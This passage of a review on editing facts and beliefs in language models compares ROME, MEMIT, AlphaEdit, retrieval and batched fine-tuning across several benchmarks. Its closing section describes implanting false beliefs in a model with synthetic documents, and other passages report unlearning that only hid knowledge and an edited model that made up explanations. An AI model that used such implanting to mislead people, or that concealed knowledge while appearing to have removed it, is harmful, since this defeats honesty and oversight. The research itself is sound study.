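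The table leaves out the penalty that Fang and colleagues place on large changes. At its default strength, the penalty would stop this edit halfway, at (0, 0.5). It matters most when little of the new key lies in free directions. For a key of (1, 0.1), the second row would have to be (0, 10) to raise the output by 1, because only the 0.1 entry lies in a free direction. The penalty would limit the edit to about 1% of the intended change, but without it the edit would greatly change the output for any unprotected key that used the second direction.

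A layer has at most as many independent directions as neurons, and each preserved key that is independent of the others uses one up. A model with broader knowledge should therefore have less room for harmless edits. This geometrical argument depends on how much the keys for different subjects differ, because even a million facts would take up little room if their keys shared the same few directions.

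Fang and colleagues take the preserved keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the number of neurons in a layer, so hardly any direction is strictly unused. They therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes the protection close to exact for the sampled facts. Knowledge of programming or of another language is protected only to the extent that it shares directions with the Wikipedia sample.

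Facts that resemble the edited one are also at risk, because their keys are likely to share the part that the edit acts on. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score for leaving similar facts unchanged fell from 89% to 68%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same result. They note that the method calculates the free directions only once, from a fixed sample, and that the guarantee assumes the editor has found the right key for the subject. AlphaEdit protects facts inserted by earlier edits with a penalty instead of the projection, so later edits can still disturb them.

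### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues offered ROME's success as support for their tracing results. When they applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the subject's last token. Edits in the middle layers carried over best to rewordings, and this effect peaked at layer 18. On average, the places where edits worked well matched those identified by tracing.

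In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing an individual fact works better at the layer where tracing locates it. For example, if tracing locates a fact at layer 17, editing layer 17 should work better for that fact than editing layer 5. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Many facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, including some in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

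They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. The score for an edit was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 2% to 51% would score 0.5. They calculated how much of the score's variance they could predict from the layer, the tracing result at that layer, or both.

| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
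|---|---|
| Tracing result | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Layer and tracing result | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, tracing results explained another 0.1 percentage points of the variance in edit success. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, edits even worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing results (correlation −0.13).

These figures alone are weak evidence, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variance therefore probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing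 still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for scores based on rewordings and neighbouring facts.

The one exception was a task designed to imitate tracing, in which Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject and fine-tuned the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing explained about 3% of the variance beyond what the layer explained, compared with at most 1.5% in the other tests. The relationship was statistically clear but too weak to be useful, and a developer would have no reason to make such an edit. Even on this task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

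A likely explanation is that each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override the others. Hase and colleagues find this puzzling, because swapping a model's layers around usually damages it badly. They do not dismiss tracing, which drew attention to the subject's last token and the feed-forward blocks, both of which turned out to be good places to edit. But a developer cannot use tracing to determine which layer to change for a particular fact.

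### What a successful edit proves

When editing a component changes a model's behaviour, researchers often conclude that the component is responsible for that behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests this reasoning on truthfulness, in a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads.

The test starts by applying the kind of activation steering that Li and colleagues used against toxicity to the 16 attention heads where classifiers best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting these heads made the answers more truthful, while shifting 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Researchers would usually conclude from this that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

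But the method calculates the shift from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so a poor result at a random head could just mean that the shift was poor. The researchers therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using a form of LoRA restricted to those heads. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning without that restriction. An edit trained at 16 random heads often worked just as well.

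Next they tried single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, 5 each matched the unrestricted fine-tuning on their own, so the behaviour cannot be located solely in any one of them. The classifiers had not been especially accurate on any of these five. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only rates answers written by someone else, so they may still have some connection with what the model represents as true.

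A single fact might be confined to a smaller part of the model than a broad disposition like truthfulness, but the same logic applies to both. A successful edit shows that changing that location is enough to alter the output. To show that the location is special, researchers must also show that equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail.

Being able to choose where to edit is useful to a developer who only wants the model to give a new answer, but an edit at an unrelated location may leave the old information in place.

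### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does matter when the goal is a repair that works for other forms of the question and survives retraining. They object that causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, and so may favour those that extract a fact and put it into words. Changing these components can block one route to the answer while leaving the fact available through others. They instead target the earlier fact-lookup stage, in which feed-forward blocks add information about the subject to the model's internal representation of it.

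They located this stage in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using two kinds of facts. The first was the sport each of 1,567 athletes plays. They trained classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, since the model must be adding the information there.

The second kind came from CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for such classifiers. Guo and colleagues first identified the components that directly affected the answer, which they took to perform the extraction. They then searched for the feed-forward blocks that most affected the answer through those components, and treated these as the lookup stage.

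The researchers edited the facts by fine-tuning only the lookup components. The training rewarded the new answers and included other facts and general text to limit unintended damage. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components chosen by tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters, so the size of the edit could not explain differences between their results.

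The researchers trained the edits using sentence completion, then asked for the same facts in multiple-choice form to see whether the edits carried over. To test whether the edits lasted, they retrained each model on the original answers to half of the edited facts and checked whether the original answers to the other half also returned. Edits to the lookup stage held up best. The old answers were harder to bring out with multiple-choice questions, and they returned more slowly or not at all during retraining. Classifiers applied to the model's internal states also found more of the new answer and less of the old one. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

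This does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who scored an edit mainly by whether the answer changed. Edits at many locations can pass that test, and Guo and colleagues add tests that fewer pass. They also partly answer the objection in the 2025 analysis by including random locations trained in the same way. Their study shows that the location of an edit can affect how well it lasts, but it does not establish that durable edits are possible only in the lookup layers.

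The approach takes more work than applying a formula, because finding the lookup stage required manual analysis, with a different procedure for each set of facts. The edits covered 16 or 64 facts at a time, or all the athletes in one sport. An athlete's sport is also an unusually simple fact, with a handful of possible answers. A developer may find no equivalent lookup stage for a mistaken belief about history or a habit of flattery.

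### Readable neurons

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at two companies argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had thought. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, looking at a single neuron reveals little, and researchers first have to train a second model to separate the concepts.

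Nick Cammarata disputed this in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons group related things and that observers had missed the connection. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. When positive and negative activations were counted separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs.

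The audit of an older model, GPT-2 XL, bears more directly on editing because Meng and colleagues developed ROME on that model. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Better tools explain part of the increase, and the two figures measure slightly different things. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they will activate.

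In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's state. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, so facts are spread out. Researchers can still interpret these neurons, because most of them represented something related to the fact.

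Editing a neuron can be risky even when its output is easy to interpret. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who changed the neuron's output to correct one of these facts could damage the other.

The two-dimensional example has the same problem. The entries in a key are the activations of two neurons, and ROME's change of 0.2 alters what the first neuron contributes to the second output. This affects every key that uses the first neuron, even if people understand what that neuron represents. A developer could use readable neurons to identify in advance which other facts share the neurons that an edit will change, and then test those facts, but readable neurons do not create free directions in a layer that is already full. Current editors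 calculate their changes from the covariance of the keys and take no account of meaning.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. If so, an edit can supply the same information from many layers, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues could override a fact by editing layers far from where tracing had located it. The choice of layer would also matter less for changing an answer, though it might still matter for removing the old answer.

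Readable neurons may help more with finding a failure and checking its repair than with the edit itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and used the differences to uncover hidden behaviours. They also examined models that had been made to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer could run the same kind of check after an edit, without guessing which question might bring back the old answer.

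How much to trust such a check depends on how complete the descriptions are. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and doubts that anyone can guarantee a full picture of what a neuron does. Gaps in a description could matter a great deal for editing. The description may explain most of a neuron's activity, but changing the neuron's output weights also affects the rare cases it leaves out.

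## Benchmarks of fact editing

Editing a network in any of many places can override an answer, but the edited model also has to work in practical use. For several years, editing methods had success rates above 95% on fact-editing benchmarks. The scores fell by half or more when researchers asked for the same facts in more realistic ways.

### How edits are scored

Most benchmarks test the edited model on up to four things: the edited prompt (reliability), rewordings of it (generalisation), unrelated questions (locality) and consequences of the edit (portability). The names vary between papers. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) call the first three efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Like many researchers, they do not list portability among the standard measures.

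Researchers also disagree about what counts as a right answer. The loosest rule counts an edit as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. If the new answer has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, the edit passes, although the model will almost certainly write something else. A stricter rule requires the model's most likely tokens to match the new answer. Under the strictest rule, the model writes freely and a person or another model judges the result.

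The two most widely used test sets are ZsRE, which contains questions from a 2017 dataset on extracting facts from text, and CounterFact, which contains 21,919 statements. In both, the new answers are usually false, so the model is unlikely to have learned them already, but a developer normally wants to replace a false answer with a true one. Many of CounterFact's "rewordings" repeat the original prompt after some irrelevant text, so they test robustness to distracting text more than to new phrasing.

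Newer benchmarks use real facts. WikiBigEdit has more than 500,000 questions and answers that software extracts from Wikipedia. QAEdit has 19,249 questions from three collections researchers already use to test factual knowledge. In one QAEdit entry, the fact to teach the model is that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. A reworded question then asks who her spouse was, and another asks when a clock tower in London was built, to check whether the edit damaged unrelated knowledge.

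### Letting the model write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built QAEdit to test whether editing methods can correct a model's real mistakes. They applied six methods, one edit at a time, to questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly. The edited models gave the right answer 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the conventional test. The new questions explain little of the gap, since the more realistic test also lowered average reliability across three models to 44% on ZsRE and 56% on CounterFact.

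One cause is teacher forcing, a training technique in which the model is given the correct earlier tokens regardless of what it predicted. Suppose the right answer is a four-token name and the edited model gets the first token wrong. In ordinary use, the model continues from that mistake and probably gives a different name. With teacher forcing, the tester replaces the wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. The model can then often get the other three tokens right, so it scores 75% even though it would not have given that name in ordinary use.

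Yang, Sun and colleagues varied the test conditions separately on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be ordered so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M fine-tunes one part of the network on the new answer. WISE and GRACE store edits in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
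| Conventional test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For every method that still worked by the last step, that step lowered the score more than removing teacher forcing did. The conventional test cuts the model's output to the length of the right answer, so it ignores any text after that point. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then repeated the name over and over. Another correctly began with "April 1st" but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

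A model that gives the right name but fails to stop has arguably learned the fact. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier editing code left out the token that marks the end of an answer, so the models had no example of when to stop. Part of the fall therefore comes from a formatting fault that a developer can easily fix. The losses in the middle rows are harder to attribute to formatting, because there the model gave a wrong answer within the allowed length.

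A deployed model needs more than one correction. When Yang, Sun and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another, FT-M kept an average reliability of 40.5% across three models. They report an average of 9.3% for all the other methods, but that figure matches their table only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is just under 3%. FT-M also changed many unrelated answers, with locality scores of 7%, 20% and 0.4% in the three models. GRACE scored 100% on locality but about 2% on the edits themselves.

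They then split 100 corrections into five batches and used MEMIT to apply one batch after another. The first batch had a high success rate initially, but the rate fell sharply as they applied later batches. Each new batch also had a lower initial success rate than the one before.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

A model could also pass the usual tests by linking a name to a new word and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested for this with negation. They edited a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", then gave it the same prompt with "not" at the end. A model that had learned the new fact should avoid "English", but the edited models usually produced it.

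They also reversed the experiment: they edited the model with the statement that her mother language is *not* English, then gave it the ordinary prompt. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the new word after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

| Test set | Ordinary edit, ordinary prompt | Ordinary edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
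| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wikidata set | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

The last column shows the most serious failure. A developer who used AlphaEdit to teach the model that a statement is false would usually have taught it that the statement is true. The other eight methods gave broadly similar results on this model. Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, which looks for the smallest change that forces a chosen output. An editing method is optimised on cases where the model should output "English" and gets no examples where it shouldn't, so nothing discourages a shortcut.

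The results for negated prompts are hard to interpret because the main comparison lacks an unedited model. Language models often handle negation badly, and the original model might complete "is not" with "French" just as readily. If so, the edited fact would behave much like any other fact. Not every edit leads to the failure, since the rate on the Wikidata set is 4.2%, and the form of the prompts may account for much of the difference.

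In a second test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. On CounterFact, nine methods had made Qwen 2.5 7B produce the new answer between 65% and 94% of the time, but the edited models called the statement true in only 27% to 37% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower scores suggest that many of the models still judged the statement by the old fact, although a general tendency to answer "false" would also produce low scores. Liu and colleagues do not compare these scores with the models' answers to unedited true statements.

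### Consequences of an edit

Changing one fact usually makes others out of date. RippleEdits, a test set of about 5,000 edits, checks whether an edited model gets these related facts right. Logical generalisation questions cover facts that follow from the meaning of the relation. If an edit makes Ben Ada's brother, for example, then Ada is Ben's sister. Other questions combine the edited fact with a second one, for example by asking for the party of Germany's new chancellor, or refer to the subject by another name. The set also checks whether facts that the edit should not affect stay the same.

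AlphaEdit does poorly on questions about the consequences of an edit. Ren and colleagues applied the edits in the Wikidata set, which come from RippleEdits, to Llama 3.1 8B one after another and had another model judge its freely written answers. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model got 30.5% of the edited prompts right but only 8.1% of the questions about consequences. The unedited model had already scored 3.9% on those questions, so the edits added about four percentage points. On ZsRE, the corresponding scores with AlphaEdit were 69.5% and 8.6%.

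Damage from sequential edits cannot explain these low scores, because single edits did no better. After one ZsRE edit, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit answered about 80% of the edited prompts correctly, but only 9% to 13% of the questions about the edit's consequences. An editor changes what the model retrieves for one subject, but its calculation does not identify which of the model's other answers depend on the old one.

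Models that reason at length before answering are also hard to edit. No weight-editing method tested on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B got more than 43% of single ZsRE edits right. Ren and colleagues found that an edit sometimes produced the intended next token, but the model then reasoned back to the old fact. In other cases, the model made up a plausible explanation for the new answer.

Events are harder still to edit, because one event changes several facts at once. Ren and colleagues had a language model break each event in the ELKEN dataset into separate facts for the editing methods to apply. After sequential editing, Llama 3.1 8B answered 14% of the questions about the events correctly with AlphaEdit and none with ROME, compared with 7% before editing.

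### Collapse after many edits

As edits accumulate, some editors fail gradually, while others fail abruptly, with almost no earlier decline. Ren and colleagues measured reliability on ZsRE after different numbers of edits to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% |
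| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% |

MEMIT showed few problems after 500 edits, but by 1,000 edits every score had fallen to zero, including the score on unrelated questions.

Edit success and locality, the usual measures of fact editing, can miss a collapse in a model's general knowledge. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) applied 1,000 CounterFact edits to two models and tested their general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Three of the five pairings of model and method fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. AlphaEdit left Qwen 2.5 7B at 27.5%, MEMIT left Mistral 7B at 24.3%, and LoRA with aggressive settings left Mistral at 21.3%. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal.

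The scoring rule probably explains how both results can be true. Anand notes that editing papers usually define success by comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers. A ruined model can still give the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would never generate either.

Anand estimated the statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made both methods somewhat less stable. But Yang, Tang and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit failed on Qwen. They averaged each model's scores on five general benchmarks after 3,000 ZsRE edits. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B fell only from 57 to 55, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 59 to 16 and Mistral 7B from 45 to 15. AlphaEdit's good results on Llama evidently do not carry over to other models at its usual settings. MEMIT did the least damage to Qwen, whose average fell from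 59 to 48 after the same edits, while Llama's fell from 57 to 26 and Mistral's from 45 to 18. In Anand's test, MEMIT left Qwen at 60.5% on MMLU, close to the original 62.8%.

### Directions that carry little signal

Ren and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation for why a small edit can do wide damage. The output they measure in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, which one can also describe as a combination of 4,096 perpendicular directions. On ordinary text, the output varies a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. They ran n = 100,000 text samples through the model and calculated a singular value σ for each direction. The typical size of the signal along a direction is σ/√n. If an edit shifts the output by c along that direction, the shift relative to the normal signal is

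R = √n × |c| / σ.

In layer 15, the largest singular value is about 505, so the typical signal is 1.6 and a shift of 0.01 changes it by 0.6%. The smallest is 0.00012, so the typical signal is 0.0000004 and the same shift is about 26,000 times as large as the signal. Later layers depend on the relative positions of these outputs, so Ren and colleagues argue that these distortions can spread through the network and disturb unrelated knowledge. If successive edits push in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

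The argument assumes that some directions carry very little signal, which the measurements support. It also assumes that each edit is small enough for a straight-line approximation to describe its effect, and that the directions stay roughly fixed during a short series of edits. But Ren and colleagues found that the weak directions drift quickly as edits accumulate. They think this makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts, but it also means the formula no longer describes what is happening.

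For ROME, larger values of R went with worse scores on all four measures, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. MEMIT showed a similar pattern except on rewordings. AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation on any measure. These correlations are weak evidence that the distortion causes the damage, since both increase with the number of edits and would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

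Other measurements in the paper fit the theory less well. After a single ROME edit to the DeepSeek model, R exceeded 1 in more than 99.9% of the directions in most of the listed layers. Yet ten ROME edits lowered the model's average mathematics score only from 53.5% to 50.7%, so a shift larger than the normal signal is evidently not enough to break a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the shift in layers 10 to 30 is also identical to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Three different edits are unlikely to produce the same values, so something other than the edits may have contributed to the measurement.

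Ren and colleagues say that the theory does not require the weak directions to contain anything useful. If the model ignores a direction, even a huge relative change in it would do no harm. They present the account as a testable hypothesis and accept that better-constrained edits might still work.

Park and colleagues examine the key, the internal pattern that identifies the subject of an edit, as a possible source of side damage. Every key contains components shared by many subjects, such as one that marks a word as a proper noun, and an edit that acts on a shared component affects all those subjects. Their method, SUIT, calculates the keys of 10,000 subjects, finds the directions they share most strongly and removes these from the key before the edit. It also limits the change in the output to two directions, one for the old answer and one for the new. They report that SUIT preserves unedited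 knowledge much better than AlphaEdit and makes the edits about as successfully. If they are right, part of the damage comes from an imprecise choice of what to change, which a developer can improve without altering the geometry of the model.

### Retrieval as a rival

The simplest alternative to editing is retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. The table compares one retrieval method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), with editing after Ren and colleagues applied their full ZsRE set to Llama 3.1 8B.

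| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Consequences | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 10.9% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 46.4% | 16.0% |

The unedited model's score of 14.3% indicates that the last column counts correct answers to unrelated questions. If the column showed locality as Ren and colleagues define it, the unedited model would score 100%. AlphaEdit's 8.4% therefore means that the model lost about 40% of its few correct answers, not that the edits changed more than 90% of all its answers.

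Retrieval has its largest advantage over editing in handling the consequences of a new fact. With the fact in the prompt, the model can reason from it as it can from any other text there, whereas an edit makes the fact available only when the prompt triggers the right key. Retrieval also avoids cumulative damage, because the weights stay the same however many facts are added to the store.

SCR had the highest average score in every comparison of this kind that Ren and colleagues report for ZsRE and the Wikidata set, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It did not score highest on every measure, though. After single edits, Qwen3 14B answered 68% of the edited prompts correctly with ROME and 49% with SCR. Some of the same researchers had developed SCR earlier, so an independent comparison would be useful. SCR also makes each answer slower, because the software has to search the store and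 the model has to read a longer prompt.

Retrieval cannot always replace editing the weights. The old fact stays in the model and can return if the search misses the relevant passage. Anyone who downloads the weights without the retrieval store gets the uncorrected model. This may be acceptable for an outdated fact, but not for dangerous knowledge, where the aim is to keep people from obtaining it.

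Combining editing with retrieval is risky because edits can make a model worse at choosing between conflicting documents. Anand gave models passages that contained a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, all about facts that had not been edited. The unedited Qwen model answered 59% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits to other facts, it answered 45% correctly with MEMIT and 47% with a gentler version of LoRA. The gentler LoRA edits caused this drop without changing the MMLU score. Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no effect on a related measure of the ability to choose between documents. Every question in the retrieval test came with conflicting documents, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

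### Training on all the edits together

Yang, Tang and colleagues make the strongest case that editing the weights can still work. They argue that researchers dismissed ordinary fine-tuning because of the unusual way it had been applied. Editing code typically trains on one fact until the model has memorised it, then moves on to the next and never returns. They call this depth-first training. Standard fine-tuning is breadth-first. It passes through the whole set of facts several times, and the model learns a little from each fact on every pass.

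In a test of how training order affects editing, Llama 3 8B was trained with FT-M on 1,000 ZsRE edits divided into five groups. After depth-first training, the model retained 96% of the edits in the last group but only 51% of those in the first, because each new group had overwritten part of the earlier ones. After five breadth-first passes, it retained 97% to 99% of the edits in every group.

The next table shows the effect of this change on three models, with every other setting the same. General ability is the average score on the five benchmarks.

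| Model | Reliability, depth-first | Reliability, breadth-first | General ability, unedited | General ability, depth-first | General ability, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 99.7% | 57.3 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 100% | 44.8 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.7% | 99.8% | 58.5 | 25.4 | 34.3 |

Breadth-first training kept the model from losing earlier edits, but serious side damage remained. Yang, Tang and colleagues reduced that damage by calculating each training step from a batch of facts instead of a single one. A step based on one fact can move the weights erratically, and averaging over a batch cancels much of this noise.

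They then searched for the best place to train. In Llama 3 8B they tested 160 locations, five choices of component in each of 32 layers, and they searched the other two models in the same way. Reliability was close to perfect almost everywhere, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a successful edit is a poor guide to where a model stores a fact. Location still affected the other scores. The models handled rewordings best after training in the early layers, and kept their general ability best after training a single weight table in the later ones. For Llama, they chose one table in layer 22.

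The complete method is LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. The table compares it with AlphaEdit on freely written answers after 3,000 ZsRE edits.

| Model | AlphaEdit, edited prompts | AlphaEdit, rewordings | LocFT-BF, edited prompts | LocFT-BF, rewordings | LocFT-BF, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 40.6% | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3% | 3.0% | 98.9% | 49.6% | 42.7 |
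| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.7% | 2.3% | 98.9% | 74.4% | 59.1 |

General ability stayed within about two points of the unedited models. The method also worked at a much larger scale, when Yang, Tang and colleagues trained 100,000 ZsRE edits into Qwen 2.5 72B. The edited model answered 99.8% of the edited prompts and 57.6% of the rewordings correctly, and its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Earlier studies had mostly stopped at about 3,000 edits and models of around 7 billion parameters.

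The 100,000 edits were made together rather than one after another, because breadth-first training needs all the facts at once. When a new fact arrives, the developer adds it to the collection and trains again. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit for Llama 3 8B, 1,000 edits take about four and a half minutes in one run. Retraining on the whole collection after each new fact would take about 37 hours for the same 1,000 edits. Applying corrections in batches avoids most of this extra time. The developer also has to keep a complete file of the corrections, which is most of what a retrieval system needs.

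LocFT-BF has passed several of the harder tests. It works without teacher forcing, and the edited models end their answers where they should. On 1,000 QAEdit questions, a small mixture-of-experts model scored 96.3% on the edited prompts, and its general ability score fell by 1.5 points. Three models learned about 98% of 930 medical facts.

Rewordings remain a weakness, and the QAEdit model answered only 40.7% of them correctly. On CounterFact, where irrelevant text precedes the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 11.8%. Yang, Tang and colleagues raised this to 44.9% by adding similar distractions to the training examples. Fine-tuning all the weights gave much better results on rewordings but severely reduced general ability in Llama and Mistral. Qwen lost at most five points.

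Yang, Tang and colleagues do not report results on negated prompts, true-or-false questions or the consequences of an edit, and they do not compare LocFT-BF with retrieval. LocFT-BF trains on a single question and answer for each fact, so it has no obvious way to teach the model what follows from the new answer. The edited models may also have become worse at weighing conflicting documents, even though they score well on general benchmarks. The gentle LoRA edits in Anand's experiment damaged that ability while preserving MMLU scores. Anand made those edits one at a time, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a model that learned them together.

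## Experiments on correcting beliefs and behaviour

Fact-editing benchmarks test one statement at a time, usually by asking for a name or a date. Developers often care most about broader failures, such as a mistaken account of how something works, a habit of flattery or a willingness to deceive. Corrections to these failures have to work in situations nobody anticipated, so researchers have to test them on cases very different from the training examples.

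### Implanting a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to make a model treat a new claim as true: a system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. They measured "belief depth", which is how closely the model treated the claim like a fact learned in pretraining. In most tests they implanted one false claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 claims of four kinds.

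| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
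| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model wrote 20 persuasive versions of the system prompt, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. AlphaEdit confines an edit to directions that a sample of other facts hardly uses. It accepts only short statements, so the researchers broke each description into single-sentence edits.

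In synthetic-document fine-tuning, a language model uses the description to plan different types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises documents that take the claim for granted. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the target model with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. Each synthetic document began with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

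If the 80,000 documents averaged 500 tokens, the formula 6 × N × D gives about 1.7 × 10^19 operations. That would take about 34 GPU-hours at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 8B and cost about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus the cost of writing the documents. The method is therefore much more expensive than editing a single fact, but still cheap compared with any form of retraining.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used a claim when reasoning about distantly related tasks by asking questions that never mentioned it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked for software to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model then judged whether the answers fitted the false temperature or the true one. System prompts and synthetic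 documents both did well on most claims. AlphaEdit did poorly, as expected from its low scores on the consequences of single facts.

The researchers then challenged the implanted claims. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim in a system prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on the documents usually defended it. Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken Qwen3 32B's belief in the claims. All these challenges take place in the prompt, so they do not show whether the belief would survive further training.

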